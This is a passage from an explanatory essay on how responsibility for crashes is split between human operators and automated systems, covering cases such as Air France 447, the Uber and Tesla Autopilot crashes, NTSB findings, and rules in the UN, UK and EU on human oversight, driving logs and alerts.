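One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall warning then misled the crew. It stopped when the nose was extremely high, because the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and started again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response.

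The French investigators described the crew's errors as well as problems with the sensors, feedback and training. According to Elish, American news reports focused on the pilots and mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

In another case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to classify her correctly and was not designed to alert the safety driver, who was looking down. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

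Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer. Investigators had spent months on the cause by the time the accidents became widely known, and the operators could not have seen the fault. Her argument is more about whom the public blames than about who is legally liable, and a few well-known accidents can't show how common the pattern is.

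Defenders of continued human responsibility reply that a machine cannot answer to society, as Elish accepts, so some human must. They add that a driver who expects the maker to pay may be less careful, and that giving one person final authority avoids confusion in an emergency. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft and the final authority over it. The Überlingen collision showed that aircraft can collide when a crew doesn't know whose instruction takes priority.

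These are good reasons to hold operators responsible for what they do, but not to excuse designers, who are human too. The threat of blame can make a driver put down a phone but doesn't shorten their reaction time. The aviation rule also suits captains better than drivers, because captains have extensive training and can refuse to fly an aircraft they consider unsafe.

### How regulations assign responsibility

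In UN Regulation 171, UNECE states that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control". This applies even when the car starts a manoeuvre by itself. UNECE accepts that the car may not follow every country's traffic rules during such a manoeuvre, and relies on the driver's involvement to compensate.

The regulation covers the approval of vehicles and is not meant to impose requirements on drivers, so national law still decides who pays or goes to court. But the whole design is based on the assumption that the driver can supervise well enough to deserve the responsibility. Norway's objection to the later versions, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, challenges that assumption. When the car allows hands-free driving and initiates manoeuvres, the driver is just as responsible but has less control and perhaps less ability to supervise.

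Once the main provisions of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 take effect, the person in the driver's seat of a car approved as self-driving will not be responsible for how the car drives itself. If the car alerts them to resume driving, they will become responsible again only after a set period, so an alert one second before a crash would not transfer responsibility to them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. They must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Employers and other organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

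The Act as passed in 2024 set a starting date of August 2026 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so makers need to check which date now applies. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own safety rules.

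### How a jury and an accident investigator divided the blame

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. The plaintiffs alleged that the car had detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV but gave no alert and never braked, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a news report on the case.

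In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla has to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive.

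Tesla maintained after the trial that McGee was the sole cause and that it had no duty to warn. The judge had already rejected the idea that McGee's admitted carelessness automatically made him solely responsible, partly because he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). On that account, the driver and Tesla were each relying on the other, so nobody had control.

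The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. In July, three state attorneys general asked the appeals court to overturn it or reduce the punitive damages, arguing that excessive awards discourage useful innovation, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

If McGee had been the one injured, the same percentages could have left him with nothing from the maker. Marquette University Law School points out that most American states would not let a driver found 67% responsible collect from the maker. A verdict like this therefore protects bystanders much better than it protects users.

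Accident investigators also divide causes between people and machines, but they don't assign percentages. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, killing three people. In both, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. It listed the vehicle's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor in one crash, and Ford's poor integration of speed control in the other.

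The NTSB also found that brief glances at the road reset Ford's distraction timer, and that the monitoring could register looking at a phone as looking at the road. Neither statement of probable cause includes these findings, although the NTSB attributed both drivers' inattention partly to overreliance on the system. The statements therefore contain much more about the drivers' failures than about the monitoring meant to catch them. They don't determine legal liability, and American law bars NTSB reports from civil damages cases.

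### Meaningful human control

The phrase *meaningful human control* came from debates about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 used it in a 2013 report, and the idea later spread to other kinds of AI. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, take it to mean that people can understand a system's decisions, intervene effectively, and trace responsibility for the outcome to a human. They acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted.

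Under one proposal, AI would decide low-risk matters by itself, humans would supervise it when the risk is moderate, and humans would make the final decision when the risk is high. Stepwise escalation partly reverses this order, because an assistant system takes over only when the danger is serious. Applied strictly, the proposed rule would require Auto GCAS to wait for the pilot's decision even if the pilot were unconscious.

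The conflict is smaller if control can include decisions made in advance. Liu and Xu allow for humans to be responsible without constant operational control. The people who designed and approved Auto GCAS decided when it should act, tested it and can answer for the result. The pilots know the rule before they take off. Humans therefore have meaningful control over the policy, even if nobody controls the pull-up itself.

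Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that oversight can create an illusion of control if people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do so. They distinguish real-time oversight of individual decisions from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces the rules. This distinction suggests a way to divide responsibility for cars. A driver can notice one late alert, but only the maker can see that alerts come too late in thousands of cars, and only a regulator can force the maker to act on it.

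Most of this work assumes that a machine does the task and a human steps in. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, wants users to be able to temporarily interrupt and adjust an automated process without switching it off, and to see clearly when normal operation returns.

In an assistant system, the machine intervenes in the human's task rather than the reverse. Herrmann notes that "intervention" originally meant influencing people's behaviour, and his requirements are useful here too. The person should be able to adjust a machine takeover as well as cancel it. For example, a pilot practising landings could relax the ground-collision threshold for one airfield for half an hour. The normal setting would then return automatically, so the pilot would not have to remember to restore it. A person who has fainted can't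 adjust anything, so the machine must also be safe when nobody intervenes.

### Logs, instructions and honest alerts

A log should record each step and its time, what the machine had detected, and what the person was doing. The following invented log is for a car travelling at 20 m/s.

| Time before impact | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 7 s | Driver looks down |
| 4 s | Camera detects a stationary car |
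| 1 s | Alert sounds |
| 0 s | Impact, with no braking |

The full log shows that the camera detected the hazard when the car was 80 m away, three seconds before the alert. A driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds needs 63 m to stop, so an immediate alert could have prevented the crash. The log also shows that the driver had been looking down for three seconds by then. Both facts matter for assigning responsibility. A log with only the last two entries would omit them, and it would seem that the driver had ignored an alert.

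The NTSB found that US federal rules do not require assisted-driving systems to record such data. It recommended recording the times when the system was available and engaged, the alerts the driver received, and any faults. Investigators and injured people also need access to the log, because the maker has a stake in what it shows. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, if a maker withholds relevant evidence, a court presumes that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

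Even a good log can't always show what a driver intended. The NTSB found that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Pedal data alone can't distinguish a deliberate override from a foot on the wrong pedal.

Users need to know a system's rules before they depend on it, including what it will do if they don't respond, how to cancel it, and which hazards it can't detect. Boeing's failure to tell pilots about MCAS is an extreme example of not providing this information. A long manual isn't enough to inform users. The failure-to-warn claim against Tesla survived partly because the risks might have been hard to find in the manual on the car's touchscreen. UNECE requires carmakers to provide educational material but admits that it can't guarantee drivers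 will read or understand it. A short practice session that takes the driver through each step would be more reliable. The system's name and advertising should also match its instructions, because a driver who buys something called an autopilot may never look for the warnings.

Makers and hospitals should give an alert only if the person can do something useful with it. Fear of blame encourages them to add useless alerts, because a missing alert is easy to criticise after an accident, while a useless one appears to prove that somebody was warned. Before adding an alert, designers should have to show that typical users can respond to it in time and that it improves those users' decisions. If they can't, they should move the alert earlier, let the machine act, or remove the alert. The log should not record such an alert as a warning the person ignored.
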